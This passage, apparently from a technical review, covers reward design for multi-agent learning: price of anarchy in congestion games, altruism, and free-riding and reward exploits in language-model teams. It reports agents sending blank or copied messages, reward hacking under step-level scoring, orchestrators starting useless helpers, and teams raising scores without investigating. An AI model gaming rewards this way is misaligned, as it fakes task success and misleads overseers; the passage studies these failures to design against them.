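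A partner that always defects therefore gets nothing, and one that nearly always cooperates also gets very little, because its help is expected. If the agents treat these shares as fixed while they learn, both settle at cooperating 80% of the time. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their analysis. Agents learned to cooperate fully in Stag Hunts, but in Prisoner's Dilemmas their probability of cooperating settled somewhere above one half.

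Many of these methods require agents to know each other's rewards, which a selfish owner may have no reason to reveal. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply the same model to the other agents' observations and actions. This estimates the others' rewards if the agents value the same things; otherwise, it estimates the reward the agent itself would have received in their place. The agents still need to see each other's observations and actions during training.

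In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Clean Up, agents with inequity aversion produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much as the worst-off agent in the other group. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced more, but nearly all the extra went to one agent.

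Exploitation can also occur among agents that all learn in the same way, since some of them have to do unrewarding work such as cleaning the river or pulling the lever. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing. So they gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that had been ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then shared the job of pulling the lever instead of leaving it to the same agents every time.

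## How good the settled outcomes are

Agents can settle at an equilibrium that is much worse for the system than the best possible outcome. The price of anarchy is a ratio that compares the worst equilibrium with that outcome, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means the equilibrium is optimal. Most of the exact results concern traffic, where altruistic objectives can improve the best equilibrium while making the worst one worse.

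### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns. One road always takes an hour. The other is narrow and takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it, and everyone spends an hour. If half of them took the first road instead, they would still spend an hour, but those on the narrow road would spend only half an hour. The average journey time, x² + (1 − x), would then be 3/4 of an hour, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3.

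Selfish drivers ignore the delay they cause others. The marginal cost of a road includes it:

ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x)

ℓ(x) is the travel time when the traffic is x, and ℓ′(x) is how fast that time rises with traffic. The first term is the driver's own time, and the second is the extra time that everyone else spends because of that driver. On the narrow road the marginal cost is x + x = 2x. Drivers who care about the total compare 2x with 1, so half of them take each road. Drivers with an altruism weight of α count the narrow road as x + αx, and a fraction 1/(1 + α) of them take it. At α = 0.5 the average time is 7/9 of an hour, which achieves eight ninths of the possible saving.

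A toll of x·ℓ′(x) makes selfish drivers choose in the same way, so results about "marginal-cost tolls" also apply to altruistic drivers.

The reasoning extends to any network when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Selfish drivers together minimise a potential, which is the sum of the areas under the roads' travel-time curves. The narrow road's area is x²/2, while the total time spent there is x². If drivers respond to marginal cost instead, the area under each road's new curve is x·ℓ(x), the total time spent on that road. As *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) explains, the potential then equals the social cost, so an equilibrium minimises that cost. The result holds if each road's delay rises at a steady or increasing rate, because a total that no small shift of traffic can lower is then the lowest possible.

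### A finite number of drivers

The result fails when each agent is a noticeable part of the traffic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies several kinds of game in which agents minimise a mixture of their own cost and the total cost, with altruism weight α. In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. In a cost-sharing game, the users of a facility divide its fixed cost equally. In a utility game, the system's value depends on which items the agents collectively cover, with diminishing returns.

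| Game | Worst equilibrium | From α = 0 to α = 1 | Best equilibrium, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, linear delays | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 to 3 | 2/(1 + α) |
| Cost sharing, n agents | n/(1 − α) | n to no limit | (1 − α)Hₙ + α |
| Utility | 2 | 2 throughout | |
| Congestion, one resource each | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 to 1 | |

(Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, about 2.9 for ten agents. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved the two formulas for the worst equilibria of congestion games.)

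At α = 1, the best possible outcome is always an equilibrium because no agent can improve on it, but many poor outcomes can also be equilibria. One of Chen and colleagues' examples has three drivers, three main roads and three side roads. At α = 1, the delay on a main road is twice the number of drivers on it, and the delay on a side road equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver can take a short route of one main road and one side road, or a long route of two main roads and one side road.

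The short routes don't overlap, so if everyone takes them, each driver's delay is 3 and the total is 9. If everyone takes the long routes, each main road carries two drivers, so each driver's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27. If one driver then switches to the short route, they share a main road with two others and a side road with one, for a delay of 6 + 2 = 8. The switch cuts that driver's delay by 1 but adds 1 to the others' combined delay, so the total stays at 27.

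A selfish driver would make this switch. The others would then gain by switching too, and the total would fall to 21 and then to 9. A fully altruistic driver has no reason to switch first. If the side roads were slightly slower, switching first would raise the total, and the altruists would be stuck at almost three times the lowest total.

Settled outcomes can be much worse under cost sharing. Suppose ten agents share a facility that costs 20 when another would cost 1. Each pays 2, so a selfish agent would leave and pay 1. The other nine would still pay 20 between them, so the total would rise to 21. At α = 0.5, the agent's own saving and the rise in the total cancel out. A fully altruistic agent never leaves alone, however expensive the first facility is, because the group saves money only if all ten leave.

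Altruism does help when every agent picks a single resource from the same list, as when identical jobs choose among servers. Agents can then make any worthwhile rearrangement one move at a time, and Chen and colleagues prove that fully altruistic agents reach the best outcome if they settle on definite choices rather than random ones. If two agents each choose at random between two identical servers, with delays equal to the number of jobs, the expected total delay is 3 instead of 2, and neither agent can lower it by changing its own choice, whatever the altruism weight.

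### When only some drivers are altruistic

Even when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, altruism can increase total travel time if only some drivers are altruistic. This matters for a company that designs self-driving cars to reduce congestion among human drivers. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) compares the total travel time of a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers with the total if everyone were selfish. It considers series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

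With linear delays, traffic that is half altruistic and half selfish can have 1.5 times the travel time of all-selfish traffic. The harm is largest at an even split and disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. It also grows as delays get steeper: if delays rise with the p-th power of traffic, the largest ratio is 1 + p/2.

The figure of 1.5 is higher than the price of anarchy for selfish drivers with linear delays, which is at most 4/3 in any network. Brown divides by the all-selfish cost, while the price of anarchy divides by the lowest possible cost. Since the all-selfish cost is never below the lowest possible cost, the mixture's price of anarchy is at least 1.5, which is still above 4/3.

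An example in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) reaches this limit. Two groups of drivers each have one unit of traffic. One road always takes 2 hours, a second takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic, and a third always takes 1 hour. The first group cannot use the third road. If all the drivers are selfish, the first group takes the second road and the second group takes the third road. Everyone spends an hour, so the total travel time is 2.

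Now suppose the first group becomes altruistic. When the congestible road carries one unit of traffic, an extra driver there adds 2 hours to the total travel time, the same as on the slow road, so the altruists are willing to take the slow road. But selfish drivers take their place until the congestible road takes an hour again. The altruists now spend 2 hours and the selfish drivers still spend 1, so the total is 3. If the slow road took slightly less than 2 hours, this would be the only equilibrium.

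Hill and Brown also found conditions that rule out such harm in series-parallel networks. All drivers must have access to the same routes, and these must include every possible path through the network. Converting selfish drivers to altruism then never raises the total travel time, even if only a small share are converted. Both conditions matter. In another of their examples, all drivers have the same routes but one combination of roads is closed to everyone, and making half the drivers altruistic raises the total from 4 to 5.

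### Rewards designed for the best guarantee

A designer can choose rewards for the outcomes they lead to, even if the rewards don't match the system objective. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) does this for tolls on a finite number of drivers. When k drivers use a road and each is delayed by c(k), the marginal-cost toll is (k − 1)[c(k) − c(k − 1)]. The toll plus the driver's own delay is k·c(k) − (k − 1)·c(k − 1), the amount total delay would fall if that driver left the road. This sum is the cost version of a difference reward. Shared and difference rewards have the same equilibria, so the marginal-cost column below covers both.

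| Delays rise with | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best local toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 |
| Its square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 |
| Its cube | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 |
| Its fourth power | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.452 |

In every row, the worst equilibrium is worse with marginal-cost tolls than with no tolls. The best local toll depends only on the road's own delay function and the number of drivers on it. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) reports that tolls that can use any information do only slightly better. Even a fixed toll on each road, which does not change with traffic, lowers the first figure to 2.15.

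These results are consistent with the ones for negligibly small drivers. On a fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows. But the table gives the worst case over all networks, and the worst network can change as drivers are added.

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, apply the same approach to rewards for artificial agents. When k agents use a resource worth v, each receives v·f(k), and the designer chooses the numbers f(1), f(2) and so on. They write one linear inequality for each combination of how many agents use a resource at an equilibrium, how many use it in the best outcome, and how many use it in both. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the f with the best guarantee.

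The table shows the result for coverage problems, where a resource, like a zone in the earlier example, counts only once no matter how many agents choose it. The guarantee is the lowest share of the best possible total that an equilibrium can produce.

| Reward at a resource worth 1 | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Guarantee, three agents | Guarantee, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
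| Equal division | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 60% | 50% |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Designed for three agents | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 64% | |
| Designed for any number | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | | 63% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/e. The designed reward improves on the difference reward by rewarding some redundant work. Suppose agent 1 can cover item X or item Y, each worth 1, and agent 2 can cover only X or do nothing. If agent 1 is at X and agent 2 is idle, the total is 1. Under the difference reward, agent 2 would get nothing for joining agent 1 at X, and agent 1 would gain nothing by moving to Y. Under a designed reward, agent 2 gets something for joining, so it joins, which lowers agent 1's reward at X. Agent 1 then moves to Y, and the total rises to 2.

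Equal division also breaks this deadlock, but it rewards redundancy more and causes more crowding. In the earlier example with three agents and zones worth 10 and 3, all three agents stayed in the first zone under equal division, getting 3.33 each. Under the reward designed for three agents, each would get 2.86 there, so one would move to the other zone and get 3.

The designed reward can also fail. If the second zone were worth 2, all three agents would stay in the first zone and the system would lose those 2 points. A shared reward would make one of them move. A reward designed to improve the worst equilibrium can therefore prevent the best outcome from being an equilibrium.

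Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, compared designed rewards with giving every agent the system objective. Across 100,000 random welfare functions with diminishing returns, the designed rewards lowered the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.144 on average. The gain is modest, so a designer who expects the agents to find a good equilibrium anyway has reason to keep the shared reward.

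The best rule changes when agents help each other, so that a resource's value rises faster than the number of agents using it. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal division then gives the best possible guarantee. Even so, if the value grows with the square of the number of agents, ten agents may get only 10% of the best total. With difference rewards, they may get only about 5%, by the same paper's formula.

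### Why the guarantees need a potential

A bound on the worst equilibrium is useful only if there is an equilibrium. All the rewards of the form v·f(k) guarantee one in which every agent makes a definite choice, because they create a potential game. The potential adds up f(1) + … + f(k) at each resource, multiplied by the resource's value:

Φ = Σᵣ vᵣ [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(kᵣ)]

Here kᵣ is the number of agents at resource r. An agent that switches resources removes the last term from the old resource's sum and adds a new last term to the new one's. The difference equals the change in the agent's own reward. Every move that benefits an agent therefore raises Φ, and since there are finitely many outcomes, agents making such moves one at a time must eventually stop.

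*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* proves that if a rule for distributing the value of each resource among its users guarantees an equilibrium for every set of agents, resources and available actions, it always produces a potential game. A small case suggests why. Suppose two agents with two actions each can cycle through the four possible outcomes, with the agent that moves gaining each time. If these are their only actions, no outcome is an equilibrium, so the rule can't guarantee one unless the designer can rule out this game.

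### Agents with private costs

A platform that pays people or firms to contribute must account for what contributing costs them, whereas designers of artificial agents can ignore such costs. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) consider a platform with a fixed budget B. Each potential contributor has a private cost cᵢ and decides whether to take part. The platform sees who takes part, but its payment rule can't depend on their costs. The value v(S) that the platform gets from a group S of contributors has diminishing returns.

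They propose paying each participant in proportion to its marginal contribution:

payment to i = B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S)

An agent outside the group gains by joining exactly when v(S with i)·(1 − cᵢ/B) exceeds v(S). The product of v(S) and every participant's factor (1 − cᵢ/B) therefore rises with each move that benefits the agent making it, so an equilibrium always exists. If agents are instead paid by Shapley value, the game can lack a pure-strategy equilibrium, even though Shapley rules guarantee one in many related games without private costs.

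The guarantee comes from a limit on how much value the agents that stay out could add. Let λ be the highest cost of any agent, as a fraction of the budget B. If agent i, with cost cᵢ, stays out, adding it would raise the platform's value by a fraction of at most (cᵢ/B)/(1 − λ). The agents in the best affordable group cost at most B in total, so adding all of them would raise the value by a fraction of at most 1/(1 − λ). The best affordable value is therefore at most 1 + 1/(1 − λ) times the value at equilibrium. If no agent's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, this factor is at most about 2.1.

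Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee a ratio below 2. If a single agent's cost can be as large as the whole budget, no fixed rule guarantees any ratio, but a rule that chooses at random between two payment schemes guarantees a ratio of 3. These results depend on the platform's value function. For a broader class of functions, in which returns need not diminish but a group is never worth more than the sum of its members' separate values, the ratio can grow roughly with the square root of the number of agents under any rule the platform could compute efficiently.

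### Worst cases and typical learning

The bounds can also apply while agents are still learning. Chen and colleagues' proofs for congestion, cost-sharing and utility games use the fact that, at an equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching to its part in the best outcome. Adding up these inequalities across agents bounds the total cost. The same inequalities hold on average for agents with no regret, which do at least as well over time as they would have done with any single fixed action. The same bound therefore applies to the average cost during learning, even if the agents never settle. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for their platform, with a ratio close to 2 when individual costs are small, and their result also holds for Shapley payments. But these are games with a single decision, and nothing guarantees that neural networks trained over many steps will have no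 regret.

A price of anarchy also doesn't measure how often bad equilibria occur. Paccagnan and Marden generated 100,000 random problems in which ten agents each chose between two targets and had an 80% chance of success. They found each problem's worst equilibrium by exhaustive search.

| Reward | Guaranteed share of the best total | Lowest share found |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 56.8% | 74.4% |
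| Difference | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Designed | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The designed reward still performed best, but all three rewards did much better than their guarantees. The random problems were also simpler than the theory allows, since each agent had only two options, each a single target.

Real delays can also be milder than the worst ones in their class. Traffic engineers often use a formula in which part of the delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. Chandan and colleagues calculated a price of anarchy of about 36 for this formula with 50 drivers, compared with 268 for all delays of that degree. The figure of 36 is still for the worst equilibrium on the worst possible network.

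The bounds don't cover how long agents take to reach an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a sequence of improving moves in their game can be exponentially long, and that finding an equilibrium is as hard as a large class of search problems with no known efficient solution. In Paccagnan and Marden's simulations of 100 network nodes choosing which files to store, nodes that took turns picking their best option never needed more than 11 rounds to reach an equilibrium.

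Agents can also escape an equilibrium by exploring, but a worst-case bound includes it regardless. In the three-driver network, an altruist who switches routes alone leaves the total unchanged, so drivers who choose at random between equally good routes will sometimes switch. The next driver to switch then lowers the total from 27 to 21. The ten agents sharing an expensive facility are much less likely to escape, because the total cost stays above its starting level until the last of them has left.

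## Free-riding and other ways of exploiting a shared reward

Under a shared reward, every agent benefits when the team succeeds, so an agent can free-ride by collecting the reward while contributing little. Free-riding can develop during training even when no agent has interests of its own. Designers often respond by adding terms to the reward, but agents can learn to exploit those terms too.

### Why agents stop contributing

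Economists usually explain free-riding by private costs. In Bengt Holmström's theory of moral hazard in teams, each agent bears the whole cost of its effort but receives only a share of the resulting output. An agent may therefore do better by making no effort, even when that effort would add more output than it costs.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to this incentive. An agent could earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or give up that reward and a further k to find out which of another agent's options was unsafe. Finding out earned the team a bonus of 1, so an agent that received a share s of the bonus gained by investigating only if s was above 0.35 + k. When k was 0.10, the agent needed more than 45% of the bonus.

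GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to this threshold, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Fable 5 investigated in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs. In its stated reasons, it sometimes put the other agent's safety first. So not every model free-rides when it would gain by doing so.

A fully shared reward removes this conflict because each agent receives the whole of W, but the agents can still learn to contribute little. Suppose two agents work on the same question, and both receive 1 if either gets it right. Agent 1 is right 90% of the time, and agent 2 is right half the time if it tries. The team then succeeds 95% of the time when agent 2 tries and 90% when it writes nothing. Agent 2 therefore usually receives the full reward when it writes nothing, and each such reward makes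 it more likely to write nothing again.

Trying succeeds slightly more often, so the average update still favours it, but the slope is only 0.05. If agent 2 tries half the time, each estimate of that slope has a standard deviation of about 0.52, even with the average reward as a baseline. Contribution estimates can reduce the noise but not increase the slope. The slope also shrinks as agent 1 improves, and would be 0.25 if agent 1 were right only half the time. With a slope of 0.05, even a slight penalty for long answers can make silence the better choice.

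### Lazy agents in two-model reasoning teams

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found free-riding in ReMA, a system that solves mathematics problems through dialogue between two agents. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and checks progress, while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions, so neither gains by leaving work to the other. ReMA trains them with a version of GRPO that gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

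The reasoning agent learned to send blank messages or to repeat what the planner had written. In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message, then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

The researchers measured a message's influence by hiding it from the model and seeing how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Instructions against trivial replies raised it to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

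Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the loss, which divides each run's update by its number of turns, T. The update from turn t is

gₜ = Zₜ / T

where Zₜ is what the update would be without the division. Suppose two runs begin in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. If Zₜ is equally large in both, the choice that led to the shorter run gets twice as much reinforcement. The longer run gets as much only if its Zₜ is twice as large. Runs with lazy messages had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so the researchers concluded that the division rewards laziness.

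This argument is incomplete, because the division also doubles the penalty on a short run that fails. The paper describes that penalty as smaller, but its formula makes it larger. Because GRPO measures rewards against the group's average, the rewards and penalties cancel out if two-turn and four-turn runs succeed equally often, and the average update favours neither. In this simple case, the division changes only how fast the agents learn. The experiments are better evidence that the division matters.

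An obvious remedy is to score every turn, so that a blank message earns less than a useful one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a process reward model, a separate model that judges individual reasoning steps, and training collapsed after only 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which agents learn to earn high scores without doing the task well, but they support this with a training curve rather than the agents' messages. Their published formula also adds the score to the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of to the reward. If they implemented it that way, the collapse may have had another cause.

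The remedy that worked, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and gives each step a credit of

outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

with all three terms on a common scale. To estimate influence during training, the method hides a message and measures the change in the probability of the next one. It then averages this change over messages with nearly the same meaning, which avoids running the dialogue again. (The printed formula has its sign reversed, and would favour messages that make the next one less likely.)

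The restart term applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier messages and begins again. It is +1 if hiding those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite. The model first had to learn to restart from examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, in percent.

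| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained | Team, instructions only | Team, ReMA | Team, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

At every model size, the ReMA team did worse than a single trained agent and the Dr. MAMR team did better. Dr. MAMR's gains were largest on hard problems, and on the two easiest tests its largest team scored slightly below the single agent. Some of the hard tests are small. The 7-billion-parameter team's lead over the single agent on the 2024 AIME competition is one problem out of 30.

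All three changes helped. On four of the tests, the 7-billion-parameter team averaged 50.0% with all three, 45.0% with the division by T restored, 43.6% without the influence term and 47.2% without restarts. Training also became more stable. The ReMA team's reward fell to zero after 150 steps, but the Dr. MAMR team's did not.

The influence term could reward misleading messages, because they can affect the next message as much as helpful ones do. An agent could also raise its influence by dictating what the other agent should write. The term's low weight of 0.1 limits these risks but doesn't remove them.

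### Five recurring exploits

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys 84 works and lists five exploits that recur in them.

| Exploit | Part of the reward that invites it | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Starting helpers that do no useful work | A bonus for working in parallel | Rewarding helpers for finishing, and removing the bonus later in training |
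| Free-riding | A shared reward for the outcome | Estimating contributions, and standardising each agent's rewards separately |
| Padding messages | Scores for individual messages | Rewarding how a debate is resolved, regardless of its length |
| Making needless tool calls | A bonus for each successful call | Making the bonus depend on the outcome of the task |
| Drifting together with the judge | Scores from a language model similar to the agents | Testing judges separately, and training one against a formal proof checker |

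Three of these exploits arise because agents earn reward for an activity that usually accompanies good work, such as starting a helper, sending a message or calling a tool. If the tool bonus depends on the outcome, agents can't collect it when they fail, but a successful run can still contain needless calls. Separate tests of judges can reveal that a judge has become unreliable, but they don't stop it from becoming so. A formal proof checker is harder to fool, but it applies only to work that can be stated formally.

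Contribution estimates don't always stop free-riding either. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* points out that marking every step of a successful run as valid doesn't penalise free-riding. It proposes Shapley values instead, arguing that they give almost nothing to an agent that duplicates another's work. But as in the earlier example with two zones, Shapley values split the credit equally among agents that do identical work, whereas a difference reward gives them nothing.

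Detailed rewards give agents more feedback but also more ways to exploit the reward. Zhang observes that methods with many reward terms tend to have smaller reported gains over their own baselines than methods with few, though the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Designers set the weights by hand in every combined reward in the survey.

### Rewarding an orchestrator for using helpers

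Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as an orchestrator, splitting a task among helper agents that work at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report, gives a reduction in running time of up to 4.5 times compared with a single agent. Teaching a model to do this is difficult because an orchestrator that uses helpers badly at first may learn to do everything itself, a failure that Kimi calls "serial collapse". The reward therefore has three parts:

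R = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first part, r_perf, scores the result of the task. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting helpers, and the third rewards it for the share of helpers that finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero over training.

Suppose an orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone but only 50% with helpers, because it hasn't yet learned to use them. A bonus of 0.2 for starting helpers raises the reward for using them to 0.7, so the orchestrator gets practice. Once the bonus drops below 0.1, using helpers is worthwhile only if that practice has improved the results.

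The bonus for starting helpers also rewards useless ones, and the finish term is meant to prevent this. But an orchestrator could satisfy both terms by giving helpers trivial subtasks that they are sure to finish. Reducing both terms' weights to zero removes the incentive to do this, but the orchestrator may continue anyway, because r_perf stays the same if an unnecessary helper has no effect on the answer. Zhang notes that Moonshot AI has not published the schedule for reducing the weights, or enough other detail for anyone to reproduce the training.

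More helpers don't always make work faster. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, measures the average number of helpers running at once and the time saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This result shows why a designer should measure speed separately from the number of helpers, though it isn't evidence that Kimi K2.5 learned to exploit its bonus.

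*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains its orchestrator on the sum of rewards for correct answers, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. The diversity reward includes a bonus based on how many calls the orchestrator makes in each round. Duplicate calls count towards this bonus, so the efficiency reward has to discourage them.

Kimi's developers also froze the helpers, so training changes only the orchestrator. The Prompt Engineering Guide, an educational website, explains that a correct final answer doesn't mean every helper did well. If the helpers learned from the shared result, training would reinforce the poor work along with the good. Freezing them also keeps the orchestrator from having to adapt to helpers that keep changing. But frozen helpers can't learn to work better with the orchestrator or each other.

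### Adding a reward for each role

Training the agents together can be worth the difficulty. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two small language models to find paths through a grid. One wrote code, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. The team solved 16% of the problems when the agents had trained separately and 96% when they had trained together. Swapping the agents' roles after joint training reduced its success rate to 6%, so each had learned a different job.

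Each agent's reward combined a team result with a result of its own:

rᵢ = α r_team + rᵢ_local

The researchers set α to 1 without tuning it. This weights the two parts equally, which corresponds to an altruism weight of one half. In programming tasks, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, and the tester's is the share of its tests passed by a program known to be correct.

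The table gives accuracy in percent for models with 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues' training method, AT-GRPO, samples four messages from the same agent in the same situation, compares their rewards and continues from the best one, whereas ordinary GRPO can compare messages written in different situations.

| Method | Path planning | Sokoban puzzles | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
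| One agent, GRPO | 47.0 | 14.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 |
| Team, instructions only | 71.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 96.0 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO | 96.0 | 98.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 |

Ordinary GRPO made the team worse on both programming tests, while AT-GRPO improved it. The comparison doesn't show how much the local rewards contributed, because the team was not tested without them.

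The tester's local reward encourages easy tests, since a correct program will pass them. Suppose a correct program passes all the easy tests but only 80% of the demanding ones, because the tester sometimes gets the expected output wrong. Suppose also that demanding tests help the coder raise the team reward from 0.6 to 0.7. With α = 1, the tester's total reward is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for easy tests and 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 for demanding ones. Demanding tests give the tester a higher reward only if α is above 2.

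Zhao and colleagues report that the agents needed fewer turns as training went on, and take this as a sign of closer coordination. In the programming tasks, the dialogue ends when the code passes the tester's tests, so easier tests would also shorten it. The higher accuracy suggests that the tests remained useful, but counting the faulty programs they catch would check this directly.

### Rewarding useful information

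A team can also learn to raise its score without communicating. In a fuller version of the game with hidden dangers, Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions, to raise the team's score. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which agents investigated fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, so the agents could avoid it without investigating. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one.

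Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, replays matched cases that differ only in the hidden danger and rewards an investigation for how much it improves the result. Agents given instructions from this method kept investigating after the pattern changed, but the smaller open models still often failed to use information from their teammates.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward individual messages for the information they provide. Their method, CoSIR, trains teams of two to four agents on a simple task. The team has to find which of four options has the highest total rating across five attributes, where each rating is −1, 0 or 1. Each agent sees only part of the table of ratings.

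From the ratings an agent has seen or heard, a program calculates the probability that each option is best. The team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

where y* is the correct option and Kᵢ is what agent i knows. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth one bit for each of them, or two bits in total. Repeating something that everyone already knows is worth nothing.

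An agent that makes a request gets credit for how much a truthful answer would lower Φ, whether or not anyone replies. Each agent also gives a private answer. Its reward for that answer is the probability that its chosen option is best given what it knows, plus the share of the options' totals it calculates correctly. This reward gives agents a reason to use the information they receive.

Without further rules, an agent could earn credit by inventing a rating that happened to point to the right option. CoSIR therefore gives positive credit only for true statements that the agent has seen or heard evidence for, and deducts 0.04 for a fabrication. It also deducts 0.01 for every statement to discourage padding. An agent loses 0.10 for making an invalid request or ignoring one it could answer, and earns nothing for repeating a pending request.

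The researchers compared CoSIR with training on the team's final result alone. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on seven collaboration tasks that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Before training | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR improved every model's average on all seven tasks, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On one task, the share of private facts that Qwen3-4B agents disclosed rose from 24.5% to 33.9%. Across the three models, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which an agent withheld information hardly changed, at 18.5% before training and 18.7% after.

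Rewarding both requests and answers could encourage agents to delay. An agent that shares a two-bit rating immediately earns up to two bits. If it waits until a teammate asks, the teammate can earn up to two bits for asking, and the agent can still earn two for answering. CoSIR avoids encouraging delay because it scores each message separately, so the agent that waits gains nothing from its teammate's credit. If the designer instead rewarded both agents for the total credit over the discussion, agents would gain by waiting.

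The reward also depends on a table that the program can check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to assess a message's value. If a language model judged the messages, the agents could learn to write ones that it rates highly but that don't help their teammates.

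## What language models learned when an organisation shared one reward

Designers of language-model teams often avoid training every agent on the team's result. Kimi's developers froze the helper agents, for example, and other researchers estimate what each agent contributed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents and reinforced all the agents equally, according to what the organisation achieved. This appears to be the largest direct test of an undivided collective reward. They also examined how the agents' behaviour towards people outside the organisation changed during training.

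### Equal reinforcement for every agent

One agent acts as chief executive. It reads the task, draws up a plan and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as data engineer or quantitative analyst. Every agent runs on the same 120-billion-parameter model, so the agents differ only in their instructions and what they have read. They share files and a message board, and any agent can look through another's full record of work.

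The organisation's reward is the sum of everything its agents earn:

R = Σₖ Σₜ r(k, t)

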